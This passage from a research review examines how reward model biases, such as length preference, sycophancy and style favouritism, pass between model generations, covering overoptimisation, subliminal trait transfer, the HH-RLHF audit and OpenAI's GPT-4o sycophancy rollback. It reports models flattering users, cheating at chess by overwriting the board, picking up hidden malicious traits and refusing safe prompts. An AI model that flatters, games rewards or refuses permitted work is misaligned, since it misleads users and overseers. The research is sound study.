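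The quantity of comparisons also matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a developer can safely push a policy with a given number of them. In their law, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence from the starting model. Their explanation is that training resembles picking the best of many random draws with the help of noisy comparisons, and the best of M draws improves very slowly as M grows. They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models built on small Qwen3 models, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain.

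The practical advice is to let the divergence K grow in step with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling the data then justifies only about 0.7 extra units of divergence (log 2), and going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about a tenth. Buying more labels is therefore an expensive way to avoid overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues drew all their answers from one fixed model, so their law covers how much data there is but not how old it is. The errors in their noisy labels are also random, whereas a bias errs in the same direction each time.

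### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop that Gao and colleagues had only calculated. Their policy was Pythia 410M, a small open model, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public simulation of human feedback, stood in for the human labeller. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the simulated labeller picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They ran every configuration with eight random seeds except one, which had four.

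Renewal helped. With a single round, the gold score collapsed and went negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 units of divergence from its starting point. After four rounds it stayed positive at those distances, however the researchers combined the old and new data. The reward models' scores also moved closer to the labeller's with each round. The gains flattened after three rounds, roughly as expected from the log k term. Some overoptimisation remained in every configuration after the fourth round.

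Training on all the old and new comparisons worked better than training on only the newest, most clearly at moderate distances (50 to 200 units). Training on a constant-size sample from all rounds worked slightly better than using only the newest data, but worse than keeping everything. Averaging old reward models with the new one, by scores or by weights, did about as well as using the newest model alone. With the larger reward models, averaging scores caught up with pooling the data by the fourth round.

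Two features of the experiment favour pooling, so the result is weak evidence for keeping old preference data forever. Each round supplied only about 1,000 comparisons, and the reward models that Gao and colleagues trained needed roughly 2,000 before they did much better than chance. Much of the advantage of pooling may therefore have come from having more data, which would matter less at a company that collects a million labels a round. The same simulated labeller also judged every round, so the old labels were as good as the new ones. Real pools mix labels from different groups of labellers and from before and after guideline changes, and they preserve old mistakes.

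The starting point of each round mattered even more. The safest choice was to restart every round from the fine-tuned checkpoint saved before any reward training. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. The continued policies also gave much less varied answers, which leaves few alternatives for reinforcement learning to select between. Starting from a blend of the earlier policies worked better, but it did not fix the seeds that had failed badly.

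So a better reward model does not necessarily repair a policy that an earlier reward model has spoiled. This favours the renewal view for developers that start each generation from a clean checkpoint, but counts against it for those that extend an existing run, as the Allen Institute did between Olmo 3 Think and version 3.1. Restarting would also help less if the fine-tuning data included the predecessor's answers, which they did not in this experiment.

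These models were tiny by current standards, and four rounds on one set of instructions are very different from four releases. Gao and colleagues found that a policy of 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one of 1.2 billion, which is some reassurance about scale. But they compared only those two sizes and doubted that their results would hold for models capable of deliberately exploiting a reward model.

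### What fresh labels cannot remove

All these experiments measure success by agreement with the gold model, so a successful loop moves the policy towards the labeller's preferences. If the AlpacaFarm model that Wolf and colleagues used as the labeller preferred long answers, a loop that worked perfectly would produce a policy that writes long answers, and the gold score would rise.

Part of a reward model's bonus for a feature can reflect what labellers really favour, and part can be the model's error. Suppose that labellers' choices justify a bonus of 0.3 points for agreeing with the user and the reward model gives 0.8. Better and more recent data can remove the extra 0.5, but more data from the same labellers will only make the estimate of the 0.3 more precise. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to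 look as if it was grasping a ball.

The distinction also determines how quickly old data stop mattering. Take an invented example in which 20% of a developer's preference pairs carry some bias, and each generation the developer replaces a random 40% of the dataset with unbiased pairs. The biased share falls to 12%, then 7.2%, then 4.3%, and it takes six generations to drop below 1%. If the new pairs carry the bias at the same 20% rate, the share stays at 20% forever. In general, with s for the biased share, r for the fraction replaced and q for the biased share of the new pairs:

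$$s_{\text{next}} = (1-r)\,s + r\,q$$

The share moves towards q, whatever it was at the start. Here are four versions of the example:

| Generation | 40% replaced, new pairs unbiased | 40% replaced, 5% of new pairs biased | 40% replaced, 20% of new pairs biased | Equal batch of unbiased pairs added, nothing discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 12% | 14% | 20% | 10% |
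| 2 | 7.2% | 10.4% | 20% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 8.2% | 20% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 0.9% | 5.7% | 20% | 2.9% |

The last column describes a developer that pools all its data, which was the best policy in the simulation above. The share of biased pairs falls quickly at first because the first new batch doubles the dataset, but those pairs are never removed, and their share would take 20 generations to fall below 1%. Replacing data gets rid of old errors faster but also discards good comparisons.

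Even 0.9% may not be safe, because Zhang and colleagues needed so few skewed pairs to produce a strong preference for bold text. But a developer that knows which pairs are biased can delete them immediately instead of waiting six generations. The example therefore applies mainly to biases nobody has identified, which only slow dilution reduces.

### Length, the bias everyone corrects

Developers can act on known biases instead of waiting for renewal, and they have worked on length bias more than any other. The Allen Institute filtered preference pairs by length for Olmo 3. Developers also subtract points for each extra word during reinforcement learning, give the reward model a separate output for length, or adjust its scores after training.

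The results of Fein and colleagues' mathematics test suggest how far these efforts have changed reward models. The first two columns give the share of questions on which each model scored the correct answer above a wrong one, first when the correct answer was concise (about 170 words) and then when it was padded (about 480). The last column comes from a separate test of agreement with the user.

| Reward model | Prefers concise correct answer | Prefers padded correct answer | Padded, after internal correction | Sides with user's wrong answer |
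|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 63.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 43.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 58.3% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 30.8% |

The older model could not tell right from wrong when the answers were about equally long, but it picked the correct answer 84% of the time once padding made that answer longer. The four newer models had all overcorrected. Padding the correct answer lowered the accuracy of the Allen Institute's model by 25 points, to close to chance.

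The newer models seem to penalise deliberate padding rather than length itself. When Fein and colleagues had them score 64 ordinary answers to the same mathematics question, the correlation between length and score was close to zero. A developer might reasonably want to penalise padding, but not so heavily that a wrong answer outscores a correct one.

The researchers also tried a correction that needs no retraining. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, or vector. They averaged the vectors for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that stands for wordiness. For any new answer with vector h, they then removed whatever part of h lies along that direction:

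$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

For example, if h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the corrected vector is (0, 4), so the final score can no longer depend on the first number. The same operation works whether the model had been rewarding or penalising length, because it removes the length signal in both cases.

The correction recovered most of the accuracy lost to padding in three of the four newer models and barely changed their accuracy on concise answers. The average accuracy of all five models on RewardBench 2 dropped only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The older model's accuracy on padded answers fell to 46.6%, so its earlier success had come entirely from length.

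The benefit was smaller in a more realistic test. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to a mathematics question, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the older model, and none of the other four changed by more than 0.2 points. This kind of length bias may therefore already do little harm on ordinary mathematics answers in current reward models.

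### Agreement and style resist the same fix

Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly when nobody had offered an opinion, and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. All five reward models then gave their highest score to the user's answer in some cases, ranging from 24% to 63%. The newer models did this less often than the oldest one, though the Allen Institute's rate was only five points lower. Whatever renewal took place between 2023 and 2026 reduced this bias but did not remove it.

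The internal correction, which removed the direction for agreement, worked poorly here. On one benchmark, it reduced how often the Qwen3 8B model accepted wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced how often the model accepted correct suggestions on questions it had originally got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On the mathematics questions, the Allen Institute's model accepted wrong suggestions more often after the correction (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and correct ones less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

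The reason seems to be that the reward models represent agreement with a right user and agreement with a wrong one in nearly the same way. A simple classifier trained to tell the two apart did little better than chance on most of the models. A model can ignore length because it is a property of the answer alone. Whether agreement is a fault depends on whether the user is right, and no single direction in the model's representations can provide that information. A developer that corrects sycophancy by penalising all agreement will probably get a model that is worse at accepting corrections.

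Finally, Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models score an answer higher the more typical its style is of a given language model. They took 4,800 answers by 24 models and estimated how typical each answer was of ten particular models, by comparing the probability that one model gave the text with the probabilities from the others. The correlations were weak on average, around 0.1, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2's chat models, while the older reward model gave it higher scores.

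They read this as contamination, in which reward models favor a familiar style. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAssistant released the older reward model in 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed. Text typical of Qwen2.5 may also have been better, since the test did not control for quality. If familiarity plays a part, developers have another reason to rebuild the reward model when they change the pretrained model. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF went better when the reward model and the policy shared a base model, and suggest that style may be part of the reason.

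### When a correction passes its test and still fails

Developers usually judge a correction on a fixed collection of answers, whereas training and best-of-N selection keep searching for answers that still score well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correction's results can differ between these two settings. It uses a length correction published by Zeyu Huang and colleagues in 2025, which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores.

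The correction worked by its own measure, reducing the average correlation between length and reward (ignoring its sign) from 0.316 to 0.037 over a pool of answers to many different prompts. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and there the newer reward models often had a stronger link to length than before the correction. All four now favoured shorter answers on general instructions and longer ones on mathematics questions, where the Allen Institute's model chose a correct answer 3.6 points less often.

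Pooling prompts can produce this. Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on length within any one prompt, but responses to prompts that need long answers happen to score higher. Length and reward are then correlated across the pool. Subtracting points for length removes this correlation but penalizes length within every prompt, where there was no bias to correct.

Some caution is in order because the team that ran this comparison also invented the competing method, and it reports the same results in both of its papers. The team's correction did better within prompts, but it too made the Allen Institute's model worse on general instructions.

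In a second experiment, Lamparth and colleagues applied the length penalty during training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, against the Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1, and subtracted points in proportion to answer length. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty reduced average length from 204 tokens to 170, and scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test held steady. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty had changed neither trivia accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty was responsible.

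A likely reason is that hedging takes words. Reward models already penalize it: in tests by Fein and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer included an expression of doubt. A policy under pressure to be brief can therefore raise its reward by dropping caveats, both because the answer is shorter and because it expresses less doubt. Lamparth and colleagues call the general pattern reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias shifts the pressure to another that nobody is measuring. If the developer then corrects that bias, the next generation may inherit a third. The policy's tendency to side with the user did not change significantly in this experiment, so correcting one bias does not affect every other.

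They also surveyed 30 published corrections for biases of this kind. Five made the resulting answers worse in at least some setting. Twelve of the other 25 improved the answers of a policy that had used the corrected rewards, but the papers presenting them did not include results for a stated set of other biases. None came with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

The paper proves that no test on a fixed set of answers could have predicted the effect of the correction, even if the testers knew the true quality of every answer. The proof pairs one corrected reward model with four starting policies. The test results are identical in all four cases, but after training the correction succeeds for one policy, succeeds with a side effect for another, shifts the bias for a third and overcorrects for the fourth. A correction that a developer checked against last year's model may therefore fail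 on this year's, even though the reward model is unchanged.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the corrected reward model with at least two starting policies of different lineages, using best-of-N selection or a short training run, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together. A developer moving to a new pretrained model already has a second policy for this test.

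## Do good dispositions pass on as reliably as flaws?

Researchers mostly look for faults, so there is much more evidence on how padding, flattery and mentions of goblins spread between models than on how honesty does. But developers want some dispositions to last, such as correcting users who are wrong, admitting doubt and refusing to help with crimes. If these fade faster than flaws, developers have to teach them again in every generation, and reusing old reward models and preference data will tend to make their models worse.

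One argument that good traits pass on as reliably as flaws is that the formula for reward training has no term for whether a trait is good. If a bonus raises the use of a stock phrase from 10% of answers to 23%, the same bonus for correcting mistaken users would also raise that behaviour from 10% to 23%. Training on recycled answers should also treat good and bad traits alike, because a model that imitates its predecessor copies the useful caveats along with the verbal tics. Any difference would have to come from how well reward models detect each trait, what competes with it in training, or what developers do once they notice it.

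### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Experiments on subliminal learning are a fairly neutral test because their training data have no visible connection to the trait being passed on. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then says "cat" more often when asked for its favourite animal, although it has never seen the instruction about cats.

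Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 7B they found it for only four animals: the cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues got the effect from fine-tuned teachers as well as prompted ones. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists later experiments that passed on sycophancy, a preferred language and a malicious personality.

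The effect depended on the two models sharing a base model. A preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same limit when they trained a Qwen model to count letters, then fine-tuned one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on the Qwen model's answers to unrelated questions. The Nemotron model counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.8% before. Direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill.

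A likely explanation is that a preference for owls slightly changes the probabilities of many unrelated tokens, in a pattern that depends on the teacher's weights. A student that starts from the same weights can match the teacher's numbers by making much the same internal change, which also gives it the preference for owls. A student with different starting weights has to match the numbers in some other way.

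Good and bad traits both pass through this channel. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen student on answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that counted letters with 95.2% accuracy. The student's own accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, closing about half of the gap. They also steered another Qwen teacher to cheat at a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. Training a student on that teacher's number lists raised its cheating rate from 10.9% to 58.3% of games, again closing about half of the gap.

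The match is partly a coincidence. The counting student was trained on 11,000 ordinary answers, while the cheating student was trained on 100,000 number lists and the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step. Letter counting is also a skill, which may pass on differently from a disposition such as honesty.

The channel may also be narrower than these results suggest. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for an untrained model. Dubiński and colleagues' later experiments also used LoRA, so they don't show whether the channel survives when all the weights are fine-tuned. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) likewise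 reports that the effect isn't robust across biases, models and training choices.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether scores alone can carry a hidden trait, a setup closer to reusing a reward model. The students, two small open models, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge model with a hidden preference for one animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and GRPO reinforced the higher-scoring lists. The study compared each student with one trained the same way under a judge that preferred a different animal.

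The students' preferences moved towards their own judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were tiny, and the students' answers changed in only two settings. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was a different model, including a larger one from the same family.

Kim and Choi also made some judges prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers and paired them with judges that preferred polite, gentle or neutral ones. By the end of training, the paired students differed reliably in six of the 12 settings. Four of these differences matched the judges' preferences and two went the opposite way. The design can't show whether rudeness passes on better than politeness, because it measures only the difference between the students in each pair.

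### Simple habits and conditional ones

Length can be measured from the answer alone, but disagreement is good only when the user is wrong. The reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests barely distinguished between disagreeing with a user who was wrong and disagreeing with one who was right. If simple habits are easier to learn, flaws would have an advantage, because many known flaws, such as padding, bold text and flattery, don't depend much on context.

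Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise, then trained students on the teachers' number lists. After a woman's name, the teachers answered in French 95.5% of the time and the students 23.5% of the time, with individual students ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%. The students never answered in French after a man's name. The condition therefore passed on to the students, but they showed the behaviour much less often than the teachers did.

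A second experiment distinguished learning the format of a teacher's answers from learning their content. The researchers generated a small neural network with random weights and trained a teacher to predict its four output numbers. A student trained on the teacher's text about other topics always answered in the right format, four numbers separated by commas, while an untrained model did so 0.1% of the time. But the student's numbers had no predictive value. It learned to predict the outputs to some extent only when the researchers trained it on the teacher's probabilities, and even then it explained 38% of the variation in them, compared with the teacher's 92%.

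Attitudes may also pass on less reliably than associations. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared students of teachers that loved, thought about or hated owls. All three groups came to represent unrelated images as more owl-like, by about the same amount, but their text answers differed with the teacher's attitude. Students of owl-haters never named the owl as their favourite animal, while students of owl-lovers did so 9% of the time. For the colour crimson, the figures were 3% and 65%. A teacher that dislikes something can evidently pass on the topic without a liking for it.

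These experiments all use hidden signals, while ordinary preference data show the desired behaviour more openly. But Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which Meta used in Llama 2's safety reward model, suggests that a conditional disposition can degrade in ordinary data too. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 200 models trained on the dataset, then audited it. For the harmlessness half, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful replies, then pick the more harmful of two answers. It gave them no definition of harm and told them to ignore everything else about the answers.

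The auditors read about 4,200 of the answers that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were good answers, in which the model declined or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The labels rewarded these failures just as they rewarded sound refusals. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse.

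Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older language models, which had little earlier safety training that could confuse the results. They trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied DPO to the pairs. They trained one version on only the helpfulness half of the data and another on all of it.

| Model | Training data | Refuses unsafe prompts | Refuses safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
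| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Everything | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Everything | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 2.7B | Everything | 62.5% | 26.0% |

The models acquired both the desired disposition and the flaw, and the desired disposition was about two to three times as strong. This does not fit equal transmission or a simple advantage for flaws. The models learned something like "refuse when the prompt looks dangerous", which is a cruder version of what Anthropic wanted.

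Mentions of certain groups were among the things that made a prompt look dangerous. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness half of the data, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness half. The fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but 20% of those that mentioned older people. Removing every training prompt with such identity terms reduced needless refusals in GPT-2 (to 23.2%) and OPT (to 21.4%), but not in Pythia.

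The figures for refusal are somewhat inflated. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they also counted apologies for not understanding. GPT-2 used "sorry" in 20% of its answers after training on all the data, compared with 0.1% before the harmlessness data was added. It had probably learned to imitate some of the failed answers that crowdworkers preferred.

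### How well reward models recognise good answers

A reward model can only pass on a good disposition if it scores answers that show the disposition above answers that don't. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,865 prompts in six categories. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The factuality category includes answers with subtle errors that the researchers had language models insert. The instruction category adds a constraint that a program can check, such as answering without the letter "u". The safety category tests whether the reward model scores a refusal higher when the request should be refused.

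| Reward model or AI judge | Safety | Factuality | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 84.6% | 66.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 94.0% | 79.9% | 50.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6% | 74.3% | 44.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 70B | 88.4% | 81.3% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (AI judge) | 88.1% | 75.5% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (AI judge) | 89.5% | 82.7% | 41.9% |

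The 21 leading reward models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 88% and 97% on safety and between 67% and 87% on factuality, but 14 of them scored below 50% on precise instructions. These results date from mid-2025, and newer models may well do better.

The ranking of the categories doesn't fit the idea that context makes a disposition hard to learn. Reward models did best at judging whether to decline a request, which depends on context, and worst at judging whether an answer avoids the letter "u", which doesn't depend on anything subtle.

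The safety result is less reassuring than it looks, however, because the test can't distinguish good judgement from the needless refusal that HH-RLHF taught. Each safety question combines one answer that declines with three that comply, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would get nearly everything right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a question that rewards needless refusal. Its "correct" answer refuses, on copyright grounds, to write a script for a *Game of Thrones* episode, while one of the "incorrect" answers offers a short piece of fan fiction. The audit flagged only six of the 450 safety questions, so such labels don't much affect the scores.

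Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found that the models' strengths came from different sources. Skywork's preference data helped most with safety, and the Tülu data helped most with factuality. For mathematics, the underlying language model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had different strengths, though both start from the same pretrained Llama, so abilities a model gains in fine-tuning seem to carry over into a reward model built on it. The model's faults could carry over in the same way.

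An old reward model may also score a new policy's answers wrongly, including good ones. Malik and colleagues trained the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B against 17 reward models. Reward models built from that same checkpoint raised the policy's average on nine benchmarks from 54.1 to about 60, roughly the same as DPO did. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did much worse and often didn't improve the policy at all, even when they scored high on RewardBench 2. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the policy trained on.

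This supports the view that good qualities are easily lost when a reward model is reused with a new policy. The Tülu and Llama models even share their pretraining, which successive generations often don't. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to reuse the recipe for a good reward model rather than its weights.

But the experiment measured skills such as mathematics and coding, not whether padding or flattery survived the mismatch. Presumably they do, since a reward model can detect that an answer is long with very little understanding of it. Kim and Choi's results suggest that subtler traits may not, because a judge's hidden preference also stopped reaching the student once the judge was a different model. If both results hold for larger models, a developer that builds its reward model from its own policy gets better training but also makes it possible for hidden traits to pass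 on.

### When most answers are already good

A different argument for the persistence of flaws concerns what happens as policies improve. Suppose that a reward model scores answers as

$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} + 0.3 \times \text{length}$$

and that quality and length vary independently among the answers a policy might give to a prompt. The variances of independent quantities add, so the share of the variation in reward that comes from length is

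$$\frac{0.09\,\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + 0.09\,\sigma_L^2}$$

where σ_Q and σ_L are the standard deviations of quality and length. If both are 1, the share is 0.09/1.09, or 8%. Now suppose that the policy has improved and nearly all its answers are good, so that quality varies by only 0.3. The share becomes 0.09/0.18, or 50%. The reward model hasn't changed, but half of what it selects on is now length.

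The effect on the chosen answers is larger than the percentages may suggest. If quality and length follow a normal distribution, the best-scoring of 16 answers has a reward about 1.77 standard deviations above average, which gives:

| Spread of quality (σ_Q) | Variation in reward due to length | Average gain in quality, best of 16 | Average gain in length, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.69 | 0.51 |
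| 0.3 | 50% | 0.37 | 1.25 |

Selection on the better policy brings much less quality and about two and a half times as much extra length.

The argument is somewhat weaker for reinforcement learning with a fixed β. Under the ideal formula, average length rises by the same 0.3β in both rows, but the gain in quality falls from β to 0.09β. GRPO behaves more like best-of-16 selection, because it rescales the scores within each group of answers to the same prompt. Once the answers are similar in quality, this rescaling makes small differences in length count for more, which strengthens the push towards long answers.

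If the policy's answers also become more uniform in length, so that σ_L falls to 0.3 too, the share drops back to 8%. Wolf and colleagues found that answers became less varied when they kept training one policy over several rounds. A bonus of 0.3 is also probably too high for recent reward models, since Fein and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and score in their ordinary answers.

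The second feature in the calculation need not be a flaw. If the reward model gave the same bonus to admitting uncertainty, selection would favour that more strongly as other differences shrank. By this argument, training increasingly selects on whatever still varies. Developers work hardest on the qualities they want, so those will usually even out first, leaving a neglected bias as the remaining difference.

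A disposition that every answer already shows gets no reinforcement. If all 16 answers correct the mistaken user, the bonus for doing so doesn't affect which one is chosen, and the disposition lasts only because the policy started with it. The bonus would matter again as soon as some answers gave in to the user, provided that no other part of the reward had come to favour giving in.

### What developers notice and what they don't

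Developers remove the flaws they find and retrain the good traits they value, so the surviving traits wouldn't be a fair sample even if all traits passed on equally well. As an invented example, suppose any trait has an 80% chance of passing to the next generation when nobody intervenes. After three generations, 51% of unnoticed traits would remain, good or bad. If the developer also found and removed half of the known kinds of flaw in each generation, only 6% of those would remain. A good trait that the developer tested for and retrained would almost always survive.

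On this account, traits persist when nobody notices them, so subtle flaws are more likely to last than obvious ones. The goblins lasted for several releases, but OpenAI dropped them from its plans once it had traced their source. Length bias has received so much attention that some reward models now favor shorter answers.

Some flaws would be hard to notice even for a developer that looked for them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference for an animal passed to students through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. Paraphrases of text that contradicted the preference worked about as well, raising the preference for dolphins by 18.1 percentage points, compared with 19.1 for unrelated text. In a more worrying case, described in *Mechanist* (2026), a student trained only on safe data gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of questions about laboratory safety, compared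 with 20.3% before training and 18.3% after training on safe data from an ordinary teacher.

Filtering training data by content wouldn't catch such traits, but tracking which model wrote the data and testing that model directly might. The paraphrase results come from pairs of models that share a base, so a developer that moves to a new pretrained model probably faces less risk from this channel than one that releases several versions of the same pretrained model, each trained partly on the last one's answers.

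Developers also lose good traits that they don't measure, because no test detects when such a trait weakens. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a clear example.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage and started to restore the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

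OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave more detail. Each update involves new post-training, which combines many reward signals with different weights. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

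OpenAI attributes the shift to the combined effect of the changes, not only to user ratings overpowering an older safeguard. It says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers, and calls this an early assessment. It doesn't say whether the primary signal came from earlier models or whether it was a learned reward model. It published no measurements that would separate the effect of the ratings from that of memory or fresher data.

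If the account is accurate, a good disposition depended on an existing reward signal and a flaw arrived with new material, which is the reverse of the usual worry about reuse. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the ratings signal adds two. With 20% of the weight on ratings, flattery still loses 0.4 points. With 40%, it gains 0.2. Flattery gains points overall once the ratings have more than a third of the weight, even if the primary signal hasn't changed.

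The same arithmetic would dilute an inherited flaw, so the dilution doesn't show that good traits are inherently more fragile than flaws. This good trait was vulnerable because none of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

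### Whether written guidelines do better

Written guidelines have an advantage over scores because they don't depend on any particular model. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can lose its value when the policy changes, but an instruction such as "correct the user when the user is wrong" can be reused for any number of generations. Guidelines can also specify when a behavior applies, which scores convey only through examples. Developers' published guidelines have kept much the same aims for years.

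OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update went out, but the reward signals still pushed the model towards it. A guideline affects a model only if people or AI judges apply it, examples follow it, or a system prompt includes it. Users whose ratings count towards the reward haven't read the guideline.

Judges may also apply written rules badly. The instruction category of RewardBench 2 tests whether a judge can pick the answer that obeys an explicit constraint, such as a rule about the letter "u", and Claude Opus 4 chose correctly only 41.9% of the time. A rule about flattery is presumably harder to apply, though a judge might do better with clear instructions about one disposition than with thousands of odd constraints.

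The HH-RLHF audit suggests the opposite, since that dataset shows what labellers do with hardly any guidance. Anthropic deliberately left harm undefined to get more varied data. The resulting dataset mixed trivial topics with violent crime and counted a nonsensical answer as a success. A sentence telling labellers to prefer a clear refusal with a reason over a confused reply might have prevented much of this. The audit didn't test that, and such an instruction wouldn't have helped when both answers were bad.

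When a quality is hard to put into words, a model picks up more of it from another model's outputs than from instructions. Dubiński and colleagues tried to give the original model a letter-counting skill through a system prompt. The best prompt, which told it to go through the text one character at a time and keep a tally, raised accuracy from 27.3% to 29.8%. The student trained on unrelated answers from a model that was better at counting reached 59.8%. Dispositions such as disagreeing with a mistaken user are easier to describe than a counting skill, so instructions should work better for them.

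The wording of a judge's instructions can also have side effects. When Kim and Choi told their judge to hate an animal instead of loving it, its scores kept much of their earlier pattern, because most of that pattern came from having the animal's name in the prompt. Students still moved towards the animal in three of six settings, compared with five when the judge was told to love it. The judge in these experiments scored lists by how probable they were, so a judge that grades answers against written criteria may not behave this way. Still, the result suggests testing what a rule against some behaviour actually rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that emphasising values like supportiveness in ordinary grading instructions slightly increased inappropriate agreement.

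None of these studies directly compares written guidelines with reward model scores. A fair comparison would train two policies from the same new pretrained model, one against the old reward model and the other against fresh labels from people or judges who follow the written rules. It would then test both on paired questions, with the user right in one version and wrong in the other, because a policy that always disagrees would look honest if the user were always wrong. OpenAI had no such experiment to draw on, but after the rollback it wrote that stating its goals in the Model Spec wasn't enough without strong evaluations. It also committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

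## Can a bias found in one version be expected in the next?

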